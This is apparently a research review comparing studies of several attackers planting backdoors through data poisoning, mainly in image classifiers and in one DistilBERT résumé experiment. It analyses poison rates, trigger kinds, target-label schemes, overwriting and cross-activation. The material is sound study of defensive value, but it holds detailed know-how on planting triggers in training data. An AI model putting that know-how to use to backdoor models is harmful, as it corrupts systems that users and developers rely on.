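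If the attackers are selfish, the table does not show whether any outcome is an equilibrium, because none of the games had one attacker switch from the shared label while the other four kept it. The payoff is also calculated as if every target label were equally good, but an attacker who wants stop signs classified as speed-limit signs gains nothing by joining a group that has agreed on "deer".

Averaging also affects Datta and Shadbolt's advice that, once there is a defence, attackers can expect more by not coordinating their labels. They compare the 20.3% average for random triggers with an 18.1% average for shared labels that includes the failed dissimilar triggers. With random triggers in both cases, sharing a label gives 27.4% and using different labels gives 15.4%.

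They also call using a defence the defender's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the attackers do. But attackers who used random triggers with different labels did better with the defence on. Much of that difference comes from one attacker who scored 47.5%, so it may be luck. Either way, the equilibrium covers only these few strategies, one trigger density and one weak defence.

### Algorithmic collective action

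Separate research on algorithmic collective action studies nearly the same attack, carried out by people who cooperate and may have good reasons. A group of users changes its own data to steer a model that a company trains, for instance to make it treat them more favourably. Hardt and colleagues formalised the idea in 2023. Their main strategy is a dirty-label backdoor attack. Each member adds a signal, which serves as the trigger, to their data and changes the label to one the group has chosen. Members later add the signal to a new input to obtain that label.

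*Performative Prediction* (2023) restates their theorem, which says that even a tiny group can succeed if its signal is rare in ordinary data. For a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, a simple form of the bound is

success ≥ 1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α) / α.

Here α is the share of the data the group controls, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary data favour some other label when the signal is present. If a group controls 1% of the data and only one ordinary example in 10,000 carries its signal, the group is guaranteed a success rate of 1 − 0.0001 × 99, or about 99%, even when Δ is 1.

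Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended this to several groups. Again for a classifier that fits perfectly, the bound for group i becomes

success ≥ 1 − ξᵢ × Δᵢ × (1 − A) / αᵢ − ω × (A − αᵢ − βᵢ) / αᵢ.

All the groups together control a share A of the data, and the other groups with the same target label as group i control a share βᵢ. The new quantity ω is an upper limit on how much of any other group's altered data carries group i's signal.

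The last term is the reduction in the guarantee due to competition. It is zero if every group wants the same label or if no group's data carry another's signal. For N groups of equal size that all want different labels, it simplifies to ω × (N − 1). An overlap of 5% would then lower the guarantee by 20 percentage points with five groups and eliminate it with 21. The groups might still succeed at that point, because the bound describes only the worst case.

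A later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), allows for limited data, building on a single-group bound from *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025). At each input that carries a group's signal, the group is sure to get its chosen label if its examples outnumber those supporting any other label by a large enough margin. Another group is an ally if its data support the same label for that input, an adversary if they support a different one, and neutral if they don't include that input.

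For N groups of equal size, each group is guaranteed to win at a given input if

p > (N − 1) × D + N × κ / A,

where p is the fraction of a group's data that it places on that input, and D is the net support each rival gives to a competing label there. D is negative for allies. The term κ combines the resistance from ordinary data with allowances for classifier error and chance. The condition has three notable cases:

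- If all the groups are allies (D = −p), they count as one group with the combined share A.
- If they are neutral (D = 0), each has only its own share, A/N.
- If they are complete adversaries (D = p), the guarantee fails for all of them, even with two groups, unless ordinary data already favour their labels.

In the neutral case, whether new rivals hurt an attacker depends on the experimental design. With a fixed pool, A stays the same, so each group's share shrinks as N grows. If each group's budget is fixed instead, A/N stays the same and neutral rivals do almost no harm. Attackers in Datta and Shadbolt's games had fixed individual budgets, so the theory predicts that they should have kept their success unless their triggers conflicted.

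Those triggers hardly conflict under the theory's definition, which treats every possible input separately, so two images with different noise patterns count as different inputs. But a neural network generalises from one image to similar ones, and may respond to two patterns as if they were the same. Battiloro and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds assume a finite set of inputs, and that images and other high-dimensional data would need a different analysis.

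### Experiments with several groups

Battiloro and colleagues calculated their 2026 bounds for simulated city records, with four groups that together controlled 40% of the data and used the same signal. The average guarantee was 0.97 when the groups were of similar size and wanted the same label, but close to zero when they wanted different labels.

They also trained real classifiers on data that two groups had altered, using simulated records and US census data. Boosted decision trees did at least as well as the bound in all 60 configurations, and logistic regression did in 58. The bound was informative in only 43 of the 60, so the other 17 were weak tests.

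In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan, Karahalios and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a backdoor attack on a neural network. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict job roles from about 25,000 résumés. Members of two groups inserted their group's chosen character after every 20 words of their résumés and changed the labels to their group's target. Neither group lost much effectiveness when they used different characters for the same target, but both did worse when they used the same character for different targets.

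Groups with different targets can harm each other even when they use different characters, which should have prevented it. This happened with a pair of characters that never occurred in the original data, and one group needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. With another pair, which occurred fewer than 30 times in the original résumés, the groups did not harm each other, and at low participation they did better together than alone.

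Karan and colleagues found a likely reason in the tokenizer, the program that converts text into the units a language model reads. It converted both unfamiliar characters into the same unit, so although the groups had chosen different characters as triggers, the model received one trigger with two conflicting labels. In the worst case across these experiments, a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% when it acted alone to about 25% when a second group was active.

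Attackers who want to avoid one another can still have this kind of accident after agreeing to use different triggers, if they don't know how the defender processes the data. Selfish attackers are even less likely to notice a collision, because each sees only its own trigger. Karan and colleagues also added a third group to the résumé task, which had little effect on the first two in one setup and a more pronounced effect in another.

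## Can backdoors from different attackers coexist in one model, and how do they affect one another?

Two studies found that several backdoors can work in the same image classifier. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, planted seven in one model. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 81%, about the same as when each backdoor was planted in a separate model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, planted ten and measured average ASRs between 86% and 98.5%, depending on how the attackers chose their target labels. In Datta and colleagues' 2021 experiments, ten attackers averaged only 12.7%, although each used slightly more poison.

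One backdoor trigger that failed on its own worked almost every time when other backdoors were present, and two triggers that looked alike seem to have divided the successful attacks between them. When attackers poisoned a model one after another instead of all at once, each new backdoor usually erased the previous one.

### Seven attacks at once

Alex and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18 in the Oxford studies, for 100 passes through the data. They took their attacks from earlier papers about single attackers and gave each a fixed number of images to poison. On CIFAR-10, most attacks poisoned 1% of the training set, or 500 images, but Narcissus poisoned only 25. On GTSRB, the patch attack poisoned 2% of the training set and the single-pixel attack 4%, because small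 triggers are harder to learn on larger images.

In total, about 8% of CIFAR-10 and 10% of GTSRB was poisoned. The shares listed for the CIFAR-10 attacks add up to only 6%, but the paper also mentions an attack with 1,500 images, so one attack probably had 3% instead of the listed 1%.

Each attack had its own target label, and no image carried two triggers. Alex and colleagues measured the ASR only on images from outside the target class. A model with no backdoor would therefore score close to zero, not the 10% baseline used in the Oxford studies.

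| Trigger | Change to the image | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with six others | GTSRB, alone | GTSRB, with five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Four-pixel checkerboard in a corner | 92.9% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Single pixel | One pixel in a corner | 67.1% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Random blend | Faint noise over the whole image | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Pattern blend | Faint dimpled pattern over the whole image | 99.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
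| Sinusoid | Faint stripes, with labels left correct | 18.9% | 45.4% | 57.0% | 49.4% |
| Narcissus | Pattern optimised to work with very few images | 75.6% | 99.9% | Not used | Not used |
| Frequency | Peaks added to the image's frequency spectrum | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Average | | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |

With all the attacks present, five backdoors on each dataset worked on more than 90% of marked images. Clean accuracy was only slightly lower than the average with one attack, at 91.8% compared with 91.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% compared with 97.6% on GTSRB.

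With the other attacks present, the sinusoid was weaker than every other established attack on both datasets, except the single pixel on CIFAR-10. It is the only clean-label attack in the set, so the network can label its poisoned images correctly without using the stripes.

These conditions were more favorable to the attackers than random choices would be. The seven triggers are of different types, and each has a different target label. If seven attackers each picked one of CIFAR-10's ten labels at random, their choices would all differ only about 6% of the time. Alex and colleagues also strengthened some of the GTSRB attacks so that the network would learn them. Their results show that different backdoors can coexist in one model, but are weaker evidence of how often the backdoors of uncoordinated attackers would.

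### Why did a single pixel start working?

On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack had an ASR of 1% alone and 93% alongside five others, which accounts for the whole rise in the GTSRB average. Without that attack, the average would have been 89.1% for lone attacks and 88.5% for simultaneous ones.

Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch attack made the pixel trigger easier to learn. Both triggers are in the bottom-right corner of the image, so the patch may have taught the network to attend to that corner, even though the two attacks had different target labels.

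They did not test this explanation. One test would be to train one network on the pixel and the patch alone, and another with the patch moved to the opposite corner. If the explanation is right, the pixel should work in the first network and fail in the second. Pairing the pixel with each of the other four attacks would also help show whether any extra poison has the same effect.

The CIFAR-10 results are a reason for doubt, because the patch was in the same corner there, yet the pixel's ASR fell from 67% to 35%. But the two datasets aren't cleanly comparable. On CIFAR-10 the pixel already worked fairly well alone, so the patch had less room to improve it. Training also randomly shifted and mirrored the CIFAR-10 images but not the GTSRB images, and this can move a corner trigger or push it out of the picture.

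Some of the other changes in the table may be due to chance, since it gives one ASR for each setting and no spread across repeated runs. The defences that Alex and colleagues tested can roughly substitute for repeated runs. Each defence discards suspicious images and retrains the network, so if it misses most of the poison, the retraining nearly repeats the original attack. The repeats aren't exact, because the defence may have removed some poison along with the clean images.

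On GTSRB, the pixel trigger's attack success rate never exceeded 2.4% in any of these retrained networks when it was the only backdoor, but it never fell below 91% with any of the older defences when other backdoors were present. Whatever its cause, this increase is not an accident of one training run.

The drop in the pixel backdoor's ASR on CIFAR-10 is much less certain. Across the undefended network and three retrained ones, its ASR ranged from 50% to 67% alone and from 35% to 71% when it shared a network. In the same four pairs of networks, the sinusoid's ASR ranged from 19% to 41% alone and from 44% to 63% when shared, so it probably did rise, but by less than the 26 points in the table.

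Narcissus also probably gained less than the table implies. The network for its undefended solo run had a clean accuracy of only 87.6%, about five points below the other solo runs, so something seems to have gone wrong in training. In retrained networks that still contained the backdoor, its attack success rate was between 82% and 91%. The rate still rose to 99.9% alongside other attacks, even though Narcissus had only 25 poisoned images and might have been expected to be weakened more than the others.

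Several attacks at once also made training less steady. Alex and colleagues saw large spikes in the average training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They attribute the spikes to the network having to learn more possible ways of classifying an image. Judging by the final accuracies, the spikes seem to have done no lasting harm.

### Ten attackers and three ways of choosing labels

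Li and colleagues put ten triggers into the same training set. Four are small marks: a single pixel (OnePixel), a checkerboard (BadNets), a perturbed version of that checkerboard (Adv) and an optimised patch (Trojan). The other six affect the whole image. Blend overlays a pattern, SIG adds stripes, Smooth adds a pattern without sharp edges, Nash applies the Nashville photo filter, WaNet bends the image slightly, and Dynamic generates a different pattern for each image.

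The experiments used two conventional image networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also used two vision transformers, ViT-Small and ViT-Base, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. These were pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. Each attacker poisoned the same number of images, with no overlap. Every attack used false labels, including SIG, which was originally a clean-label attack.

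The attackers chose those labels in one of three ways:

- Under the shared-target scheme, which the paper calls All2One, every attacker wants the same label.
- Under the next-class scheme, All2All, every attacker wants each class mistaken for the next one on the list, so a marked image of class 3 should come out as class 4.
- Under the random-target scheme, All2Random, every label has an equal chance of becoming a target. Li and colleagues intended this to represent independent attackers.

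In the random scheme, each attacker must have picked one label at random and used it for all of its poisoned images, although the formula, read literally, draws a new label for each image. If it did, a trigger would carry no information about its label, and a network could match the attacker's choice on new images only about 10% of the time, whereas several triggers scored almost 100%. Ten attackers who each pick one of ten labels at random would use six or seven different labels on average, so some would still share a label.

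The table gives the average ASR across the ten triggers and four networks.

| Poison in the whole training set | Poisoned images per attacker | Shared target | Random target | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 65.7% | 38.4% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 41.2% | 15.4% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 23.3% | 3.0% |

At the highest poisoning rate, the backdoors coexisted under all three schemes and in all four networks. With a shared target, average clean accuracy was 95.7%, only a quarter of a percentage point lower than with 0.2% of the data poisoned.

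In the next-class scheme, all ten attackers follow the same rule, so they don't contradict one another. The scheme is still harder because the network has to recognise an image's class before it can output the next class in the list. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on how well the network classifies ordinary images. The two transformers, with clean accuracy above 98%, had an average ASR of about 94%, while ResNet-18, with clean accuracy of 91%, averaged 78%.

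A shortage of examples may explain why this scheme fails at low rates. With ten poisoned images per attacker and ten classes, the network would have seen each combination of trigger and class about once. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the attackers' targets overlap, which disrupts the link between triggers and labels. This seems less likely because attackers with a shared target overlap completely, and they did best at every rate.

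### Two triggers that looked alike

Two triggers did badly under the random scheme even with 500 images each. BadNets averaged 51.6% and Adv 41.8%, while the other eight ranged from 88.7% to 99.7%. Li and colleagues infer that other triggers easily disturb fixed patterns. But OnePixel, Blend and SIG, which are also fixed patterns, did well.

A better explanation, based on the scores, is that a network may fail to tell the two triggers apart, because Adv is an altered copy of the BadNets checkerboard. If their random labels differed, the network would then be learning one trigger with two competing labels. Some marked images would get the BadNets attacker's label and the rest would get the Adv attacker's, so the two ASRs would add up to roughly 100%, which they nearly do in all four networks.

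| Network | BadNets | Adv | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 47.7% | 90.7% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 53.8% | 42.0% | 95.8% |
| ViT-Small | 54.8% | 39.8% | 94.6% |
| ViT-Base | 54.8% | 37.5% | 92.3% |

When BadNets and Adv shared a target, so that confusing the two triggers would do no harm, they scored 100% and 99.8%. They were also two of the three strongest triggers under the next-class scheme, where they again followed the same rule.

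The split can be much less even. With only ten poisoned images per attacker, BadNets succeeded every time on MobileNet-V2, and the published averages imply that Adv never did. On ResNet-18, Adv had the higher success rate, at 53.9% compared with 21.5% for BadNets.

A count of each wrong label the network gave would show whether this explanation is correct, but Li and colleagues don't report one. If it is correct, this is the visual equivalent of the accident in Karan and colleagues' résumé experiment, where a tokenizer turned two groups' characters into the same token.

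### Does having rivals cost an attacker anything?

Li and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks that each contained one trigger with a network that contained all ten. Each trigger appeared in 10% of the training set when alone and 1% when combined with the others. When all the triggers had the same target, the average ASR was 97.96% for lone triggers and 97.95% for the group, so sharing a network and using a tenth as much poisoned data per trigger did not measurably reduce ASR.

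This is a fixed-pool comparison, like Datta and colleagues' in 2021, but with the opposite result. The test is not very sensitive, though. Both averages are near the maximum, so moderate interference would not show if 500 images were already far more than a trigger needed. The attackers also wanted the same label, which removes the most obvious source of conflict.

Interference would be easier to detect at the lower poisoning rates, where many attacks worked poorly. But Li and colleagues report no results for single triggers at those rates, so the falling averages in the earlier table could come from too little poisoned data, competing triggers, or both. In their list of main findings, they say that some triggers overwrite others at total rates of 0.2% or 0.5%, but when discussing the next-class results, they attribute the failures to how strong each trigger is.

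The backdoors differ greatly in strength. When each attack had ten poisoned images and all shared a target, Dynamic had an average attack success rate of 90.3%, Blend 52.4% and SIG 50.0%, while Smooth and Nash stayed below 3%. Strength also depended on the network. The same checkerboard trigger worked on 45.8% of marked images in ViT-Base and 0.5% in ViT-Small.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because the tests were small: the percentages are consistent with about 90 images per trigger under the random scheme and about 450 under the shared scheme. With 90 images, a true ASR of 50% could easily be measured as 40% or 60%. An error of that size does not explain the gap between the two checkerboards and the other eight triggers, but differences of a few points are not meaningful.

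The two studies' results also differ on how well a trigger works when other attacks are present. Both put a one-pixel trigger on 1% of CIFAR-10 alongside attacks with other labels, but its ASR was 35% in Alex and colleagues' network and 89% in Li and colleagues' networks. Results for one trigger evidently don't carry over well from one training set-up to another.

### Larger photographs

Li and colleagues repeated the parallel attack on a 20-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The subset has 26,000 training images, each 224 pixels wide, compared with 32 in CIFAR-10. They report results for five of the triggers on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. The averages of those results are below.

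| Poison in the whole training set | Shared target | Random target | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 60.3% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 46.0% | 16.8% |

At the 10% rate, attackers with random targets did as well as those who shared one, so backdoors could coexist without the attackers agreeing on a target. Only the Trojan trigger did poorly, averaging 31% compared with close to 100% on CIFAR-10 with a shared target. Without a test of Trojan alone on these photographs, we can't tell whether the other triggers harmed it or whether it works poorly on larger images. Li and colleagues suspect that triggers covering the whole picture become easier to learn at higher resolution, and at the 1% rate those triggers did do better than the small patches.

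On ViT-Base at that rate, BadNets had an ASR of 9.3% when all the attackers shared a target and 70.3% when their targets were random. This gap looks like noise, because sharing a target should not weaken a trigger that much and did not do so on CIFAR-10. With so few poisoned images, the outcome may depend heavily on which ones the attacker happened to poison.

### What the feature-space plots show

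Li and colleagues plotted a network's internal representations of poisoned images to see how it handles ten triggers at once. Each representation is a long list of numbers that the network computes from an image before assigning a label. They made the plot with t-SNE, which places each list as a point on a flat page and is designed to keep similar lists close together.

In the ResNet-18 plots, images with the same trigger formed clusters under the shared and random schemes, but no meaningful clusters under the next-class scheme. Li and colleagues conclude that the separate clusters explain why the backdoors coexist.

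The plots support only the claim that the network represents images differently depending on the trigger. They do not show that it stores each backdoor in its own weights, or that removing one would leave the others intact. Clusters also seem unnecessary for the backdoors to work, because the next-class backdoors had an average ASR of 78% on ResNet-18 without them. It makes sense that these backdoors don't form clusters, since the target class depends on what the picture shows and not on which of the ten triggers it carries.

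Some of the clustering may also have causes other than poisoning. A photo filter or a set of stripes changes an image enough that a network trained on clean data might group such images together. A plot of a clean network's responses to the same images would have shown how much poisoning added to the clustering. The sizes of t-SNE clusters and the distances between them don't reliably reflect the original data, so the plots can't be used to rank the backdoors by how separate they are.

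### Attackers who arrive one after another

Poison from different contributors to a dataset usually enters a model in the same training run, but backdoors can also be added one after another. Someone may download a model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tune it on data that a second attacker has poisoned. Li and colleagues simulated this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in ten stages of ten epochs each, with a new attacker at every stage. After each stage they tested all ten triggers, including those not yet planted.

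Each row of the table gives the ASRs of five of the triggers after the attacker named on the left joined. Bold marks each trigger's ASR when its own attacker joined.

| Newest attacker | OnePixel | BadNets | Trojan | Adv | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OnePixel | **91.9%** | 3.2% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 14.5% |
| 2. BadNets | 41.0% | **100.0%** | 100.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% |
| 3. Trojan | 2.5% | 3.4% | **98.9%** | 12.0% | 79.2% |
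| 4. Blend | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 5. SIG | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.8% | 1.8% |
| 6. Adv | 2.5% | 38.5% | 32.6% | **100.0%** | 70.0% |
| 7. Smooth | 1.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| 8. Dynamic | 19.7% | 16.5% | 93.7% | 55.2% | **100.0%** |
| 9. Nash | 2.7% | 3.2% | 9.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| 10. WaNet | 2.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 9.7% | 7.9% |

#### Overwriting

Every attacker initially had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 91.9%, but nearly all then lost their backdoors. OnePixel's ASR fell from 91.9% to 41.0% when BadNets joined, and to 2.5% when Trojan did. For most of the first nine attackers, a single later stage brought the ASR below 4%. At the end, WaNet, which joined last, had an ASR of 100%, and none of the others was above about 21%. Li and colleagues call this loss "overwriting".

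This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the training data. In the paper's formula, each attacker's poison stays in the dataset when the next attacker adds more, so by the tenth stage the network would have been training on the same ten-way mixture that produced ten working backdoors in the parallel experiment. Losses this severe suggest that each stage used only the newest attacker's poison, along with clean images.

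In that case the network may have forgotten each backdoor because it stopped seeing examples of it, and the rival's poison may have contributed little. Continuing training on clean data alone would separate the two causes, but Li and colleagues don't report such a run. Their closest experiment tested a defence on a network with all ten backdoors and a shared target. Fine-tuning it for ten passes on 500 clean images lowered the average ASR only from 98% to 80%. So clean training doesn't always erase a backdoor quickly, although 500 images is a small fraction of what each sequential stage would have used.

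#### Cross-activation

In the second row of the table, only OnePixel and BadNets had poisoned the model, but the Trojan and Dynamic triggers already worked every time. So did the Blend trigger, which is not in the table. These three triggers were activating a backdoor that another attacker had planted, which Li and colleagues call cross-activation.

The Trojan and Dynamic backdoors had this effect on each other. When Trojan was the newest backdoor, the Dynamic trigger had an attack success rate of 79.2%. After the Dynamic attacker joined, the Trojan trigger had a rate of 93.7%. Li and colleagues think such triggers have similar pixel patterns, and they note that an optimisation process produced both the Trojan and Dynamic triggers.

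Similarity can't fully explain cross-activation, because similarity is the same in both directions and cross-activation often wasn't. The Blend trigger set off the BadNets backdoor every time, but the BadNets trigger never set off the Blend backdoor. The Smooth trigger set off the Adv backdoor 99.3% of the time, but the reverse happened only 3.6% of the time. Perhaps the network learned some triggers loosely, so that many unusual patterns counted as a match, and learned others more exactly. The short stages might have encouraged loose learning, but nobody has tested that.

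Whether cross-activation helps an attacker depends on the target labels. Li and colleagues don't give the labelling scheme for this experiment, but the results are easiest to understand if all the attackers shared a target. In that case, the Smooth attacker's trigger would have worked before they had poisoned any images. If the targets had differed, the model would have given the Smooth attacker's triggered images another attacker's label.

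Cross-activation also makes the parallel results with a shared target ambiguous. A network in which all ten triggers work might contain ten backdoors, or just a few that each respond to several triggers. Experiments in which attackers use different target labels, such as those by Alex and colleagues, give better evidence of separate backdoors, because the attacks can all succeed only if the network distinguishes between their triggers.

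#### Backdoors that came back

A lost backdoor sometimes returned when a later attacker used a related trigger. Trojan had dropped to 4.5% by the seventh stage but rose to 93.7% when Dynamic joined. BadNets had fallen to 0.2% but recovered to 38.5% when Adv, an altered copy of BadNets, joined. One stage after recovering, Trojan was back down to 9.0% and BadNets to 4.5%.

In Li and colleagues' results, the BadNets trigger scored 4.5% before the Dynamic attacker's stage and 16.5% after it. These scores don't support another example they give, in which the Dynamic attacker revived BadNets from 45% to 100%. Those two numbers are the scores of the Smooth and Dynamic triggers in the row for the second stage, long before the Dynamic attacker joined.

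It is also unclear whether a recovered backdoor is the old one or a new one that happens to respond to the old trigger. Nash's trigger scored 76.7% immediately after the Dynamic stage, before Nash's own attacker had planted anything, so new poison can make a model respond to a trigger whose own backdoor has not been planted. Trojan's recovery may have been only this kind of cross-activation.

Li and colleagues got all of these results from one network, with the attackers arriving in one order, so it is unclear whether the last attacker's backdoor always prevails or whether some earlier triggers would survive if a different attacker came next.

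### Triggers combined in one image

Li and colleagues also tested a single attacker who puts four triggers, BadNets, Dynamic, Nash and WaNet, on the same image. The combined trigger had an ASR above 99%. They then tested each trigger alone, which shows whether someone else who happened to use one of the four could activate the combined backdoor.

At the end of training, Nash and WaNet had attack success rates of 53% and 21%, though the paper's text and graph disagree about which was which. The other triggers in the combination, BadNets and Dynamic, had rates of only 2% and 5%. Two triggers from outside the combination, Blend and SIG, reached 27% and 40% partway through training. Li and colleagues write that this effect later disappeared, but their graph still shows Blend at 21% at the end.

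The order in which the attacker applied the four triggers greatly changed these results. In three further runs with different orders, Dynamic alone ended between 97% and 100%, while BadNets alone ended between 7% and 61%. The full combination stayed above 99% every time.

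## Why do the experiments disagree?

Backdoors probably interfere when a network can't tell their triggers apart and the attackers want different labels. In the two Oxford studies, every attacker's trigger consisted of random coloured pixels. The two studies that found coexistence mostly used triggers of different kinds, such as a corner patch, faint stripes and a photo filter. This explains much of the disagreement, but not the 2021 games in which all the attackers wanted the same label and still failed. Those results may be due to an error.

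An expanded version of the ten-trigger study, *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about how the networks were trained. The table compares its design on CIFAR-10 with those of the Oxford studies and the seven-trigger study by Alex and colleagues.

| | Oxford, 2021 | Oxford, 2022 | Ten triggers | Seven triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of trigger | Random pixels | Random pixels | Ten kinds | Seven kinds |
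| Target labels | Shared or all different | Usually random | Shared, random or next class | All different |
| Poison share per attacker | 12% divided by the number of attackers | About 0.5% | 1% | 0.05% to 3% |
| Total poison | 12% | 2.5% with five attackers, 44% to 50% with 100 | 10% | About 8% |
| Training from scratch | 50 passes | About 30 passes | 60 passes | 100 passes |
| Average ASR | 12.7% with ten attackers | 12.1% with 100 attackers | 86% to 98.5% | 81% |

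### Less poison for each attacker

With the defender supplying 40% of the pool and a poison rate of 0.2, each of the N attackers in the 2021 games had a poison share of

(1 − 0.4) × 0.2 / N = 12% / N.

A lone attacker had 12%, two attackers had 6% each, five had 2.4%, ten had 1.2% and 100 had 0.12%.

Many triggers work at poisoning rates far below 6%. Li and colleagues used a rate of 1% for each of their ten triggers, and the average attack success rate (ASR) was at least 86% under every labelling scheme. In the 2021 games with two attackers, each attacker had a rate of 6%, yet their average success was only half that of a lone attacker.

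With 100 attackers, too little poisoned data is a more plausible cause. When Li and colleagues cut each trigger's share to 0.1% and chose targets at random, the Dynamic trigger still worked on 97% of images, but the Smooth trigger worked on only 38%. A weak trigger might therefore fail at a 0.12% share even if there were no other attackers.

The loss from having less poison can be separated from the loss caused by rivals. Let S(q, k) be an attacker's success with poison share q and k rivals. For two attackers,

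S(12%, 0) − S(6%, 1) = [S(12%, 0) − S(6%, 0)] + [S(6%, 0) − S(6%, 1)].

The first bracket is the drop in success from having half as much poison, and the second is the drop from interference. Datta and colleagues measured both numbers on the left, which differ by 47 percentage points on CIFAR-10. They don't report S(6%, 0), the success of a lone attacker with a 6% share, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 47 points comes from each cause.

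They did test each trigger alone, but probably with the full 12%. The first attacker's solo score is identical to its score in the one-attacker game on both datasets (95.3% on MNIST and 85.0% on CIFAR-10), which suggests the two scores on each dataset came from the same run.

Some of the 2021 games also count against this explanation. When all five attackers escalated, each one's share rose from 2.4% to 10.8% and their success fell. When only one escalated, it reached a 98.3% success rate on MNIST with a 4.8% share, despite having four rivals, while two attackers with 6% each reached only about half that success rate. Trigger size changed along with the shares, so these aren't clean tests, but the amount of poison clearly wasn't the only factor.

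Datta and colleagues use "dilution" differently, to mean that each new trigger makes the others a weaker sign of their shared class. This would explain why attackers who shared a label did badly in 2021. But it also predicts that Li and colleagues' ten triggers would do badly when they all had the same target, yet they averaged 98.5%. A class such as "bird" already has many features, including wings, beaks and branches, and a network can learn that any one of several is enough to identify the class.

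### Did the 2022 attackers really have fixed budgets?

If each attacker in the 2022 study had the same amount of poison in every game, a shrinking supply can't explain why success fell. The paper's numbers are confusing on this point. For the games with five attackers, Datta and Shadbolt list a poison share of 0.5% each. The main text gives the defender 10% of the data and each attacker a poison rate of 0.55, so their own formula produces a share almost twenty times as large:

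(1 − 0.1) × 0.55 / 5 = 9.9%.

The formula gives 0.495% with 100 attackers instead of five, which matches, because Datta and Shadbolt based each attacker's budget on the largest game they planned. Other figures in the appendix fit this explanation. The formula gives the 264 images per attacker used in the comparison of four datasets if there are 100 attackers, and the 30 images used in the experiment on network weights if there are 1,000.

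Datta and Shadbolt also write that they checked whether a lone attacker could plant a backdoor with the tiny share allowed in their 1,000-attacker games. They report that it could, though the backdoor was weaker. They would have had no reason to check this if a lone attacker had received the whole pool.

So the budgets were probably fixed, although one inconsistency remains. In the appendix, the defender has 50% of the data in the label-sharing games, not 10%. With a poison rate of 0.55 and 100 attackers, each attacker would then have 165 poisoned images, but the paper lists 300.

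When each attacker has a fixed budget, the total amount of poison grows with every new attacker. With 100 attackers it reached 44% of the data, far more than in either coexistence study. That much poison might disrupt training, but it can't explain the low ASR in the five-attacker games. Five attackers with 0.5% each poison only 2.5% of the data, yet their average ASR was as low as 6.6% when they wanted different labels.

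### Trigger strength and similarity

Weak triggers can't be the common cause of the Oxford failures, though the 2021 triggers might have been weaker than others. That year, a poison rate of 0.2 meant filling a fifth of the pixels in a region that covered a fifth of the image. On CIFAR-10, that is about 41 of 1,024 pixels, or about eight if the region spanned a fifth of the height and a fifth of the width. But the attacks in the 2022 label-sharing games also failed, and their triggers typically replaced about 560 pixels. Li and colleagues' OnePixel trigger changed a single pixel and worked 89% of the time alongside nine rivals with random targets.

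Similarity between the triggers may better explain the disagreement. All the Oxford triggers came from the same random process, while Alex and colleagues used only one trigger made of random noise. The two triggers that did worst in Li and colleagues' random-target games were BadNets and Adv, and Adv is an altered copy of BadNets.

Datta and Shadbolt measured similarity by cosine distance, and their triggers became more alike as they became denser. Simple arithmetic predicts how much. Suppose each trigger alters a fraction d of the pixels and gives each one a random colour value between 0 and 1. Two triggers both alter about d² of the pixels, and the product of two random colour values averages 1/4. The average square of one value is 1/3, so

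expected cosine distance = 1 − (d² / 4) / (d / 3) = 1 − 0.75 × d.

For densities of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.95, this gives 0.89, 0.59 and 0.29. The measured averages are 0.88, 0.58 and 0.28.

The triggers were alike only because colour values are never negative, so any two dense patterns brighten many of the same pixels. If the average brightness were subtracted, two independent patterns would have almost nothing in common, and a simple pixel-by-pixel comparison could easily tell them apart.

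A ResNet may have more trouble telling apart different contributors' triggers when they are made of random pixels. It applies the same small filters at every position and averages the responses near the end, which makes it good at recognising textures. Two patterns of random pixels have the same texture and differ only in where each colour falls, so a network could easily learn that an image contains noise without learning which contributor added it. A checkerboard, a set of stripes and a warped image don't cause this problem because they differ in texture.

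A network that recognised only noise would have to guess among the attackers' labels, the explanation already suggested for the 2022 games with 100 attackers. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the fractions of attackers who want each label, and the network gives labels in those proportions, then

average success = q₁² + q₂² + …

This equals 1/N when N attackers all want different labels, is close to 10% when very many attackers choose among ten labels at random, and is 100% when all attackers want the same label.

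None of the four studies tested this explanation, which is inferred from their results. Datta and Shadbolt come close to it in their appendix, where they suggest that similar triggers with random labels teach a model to answer at random. The explanation fits the BadNets and Adv results well, since those two triggers split the successful attacks roughly evenly.

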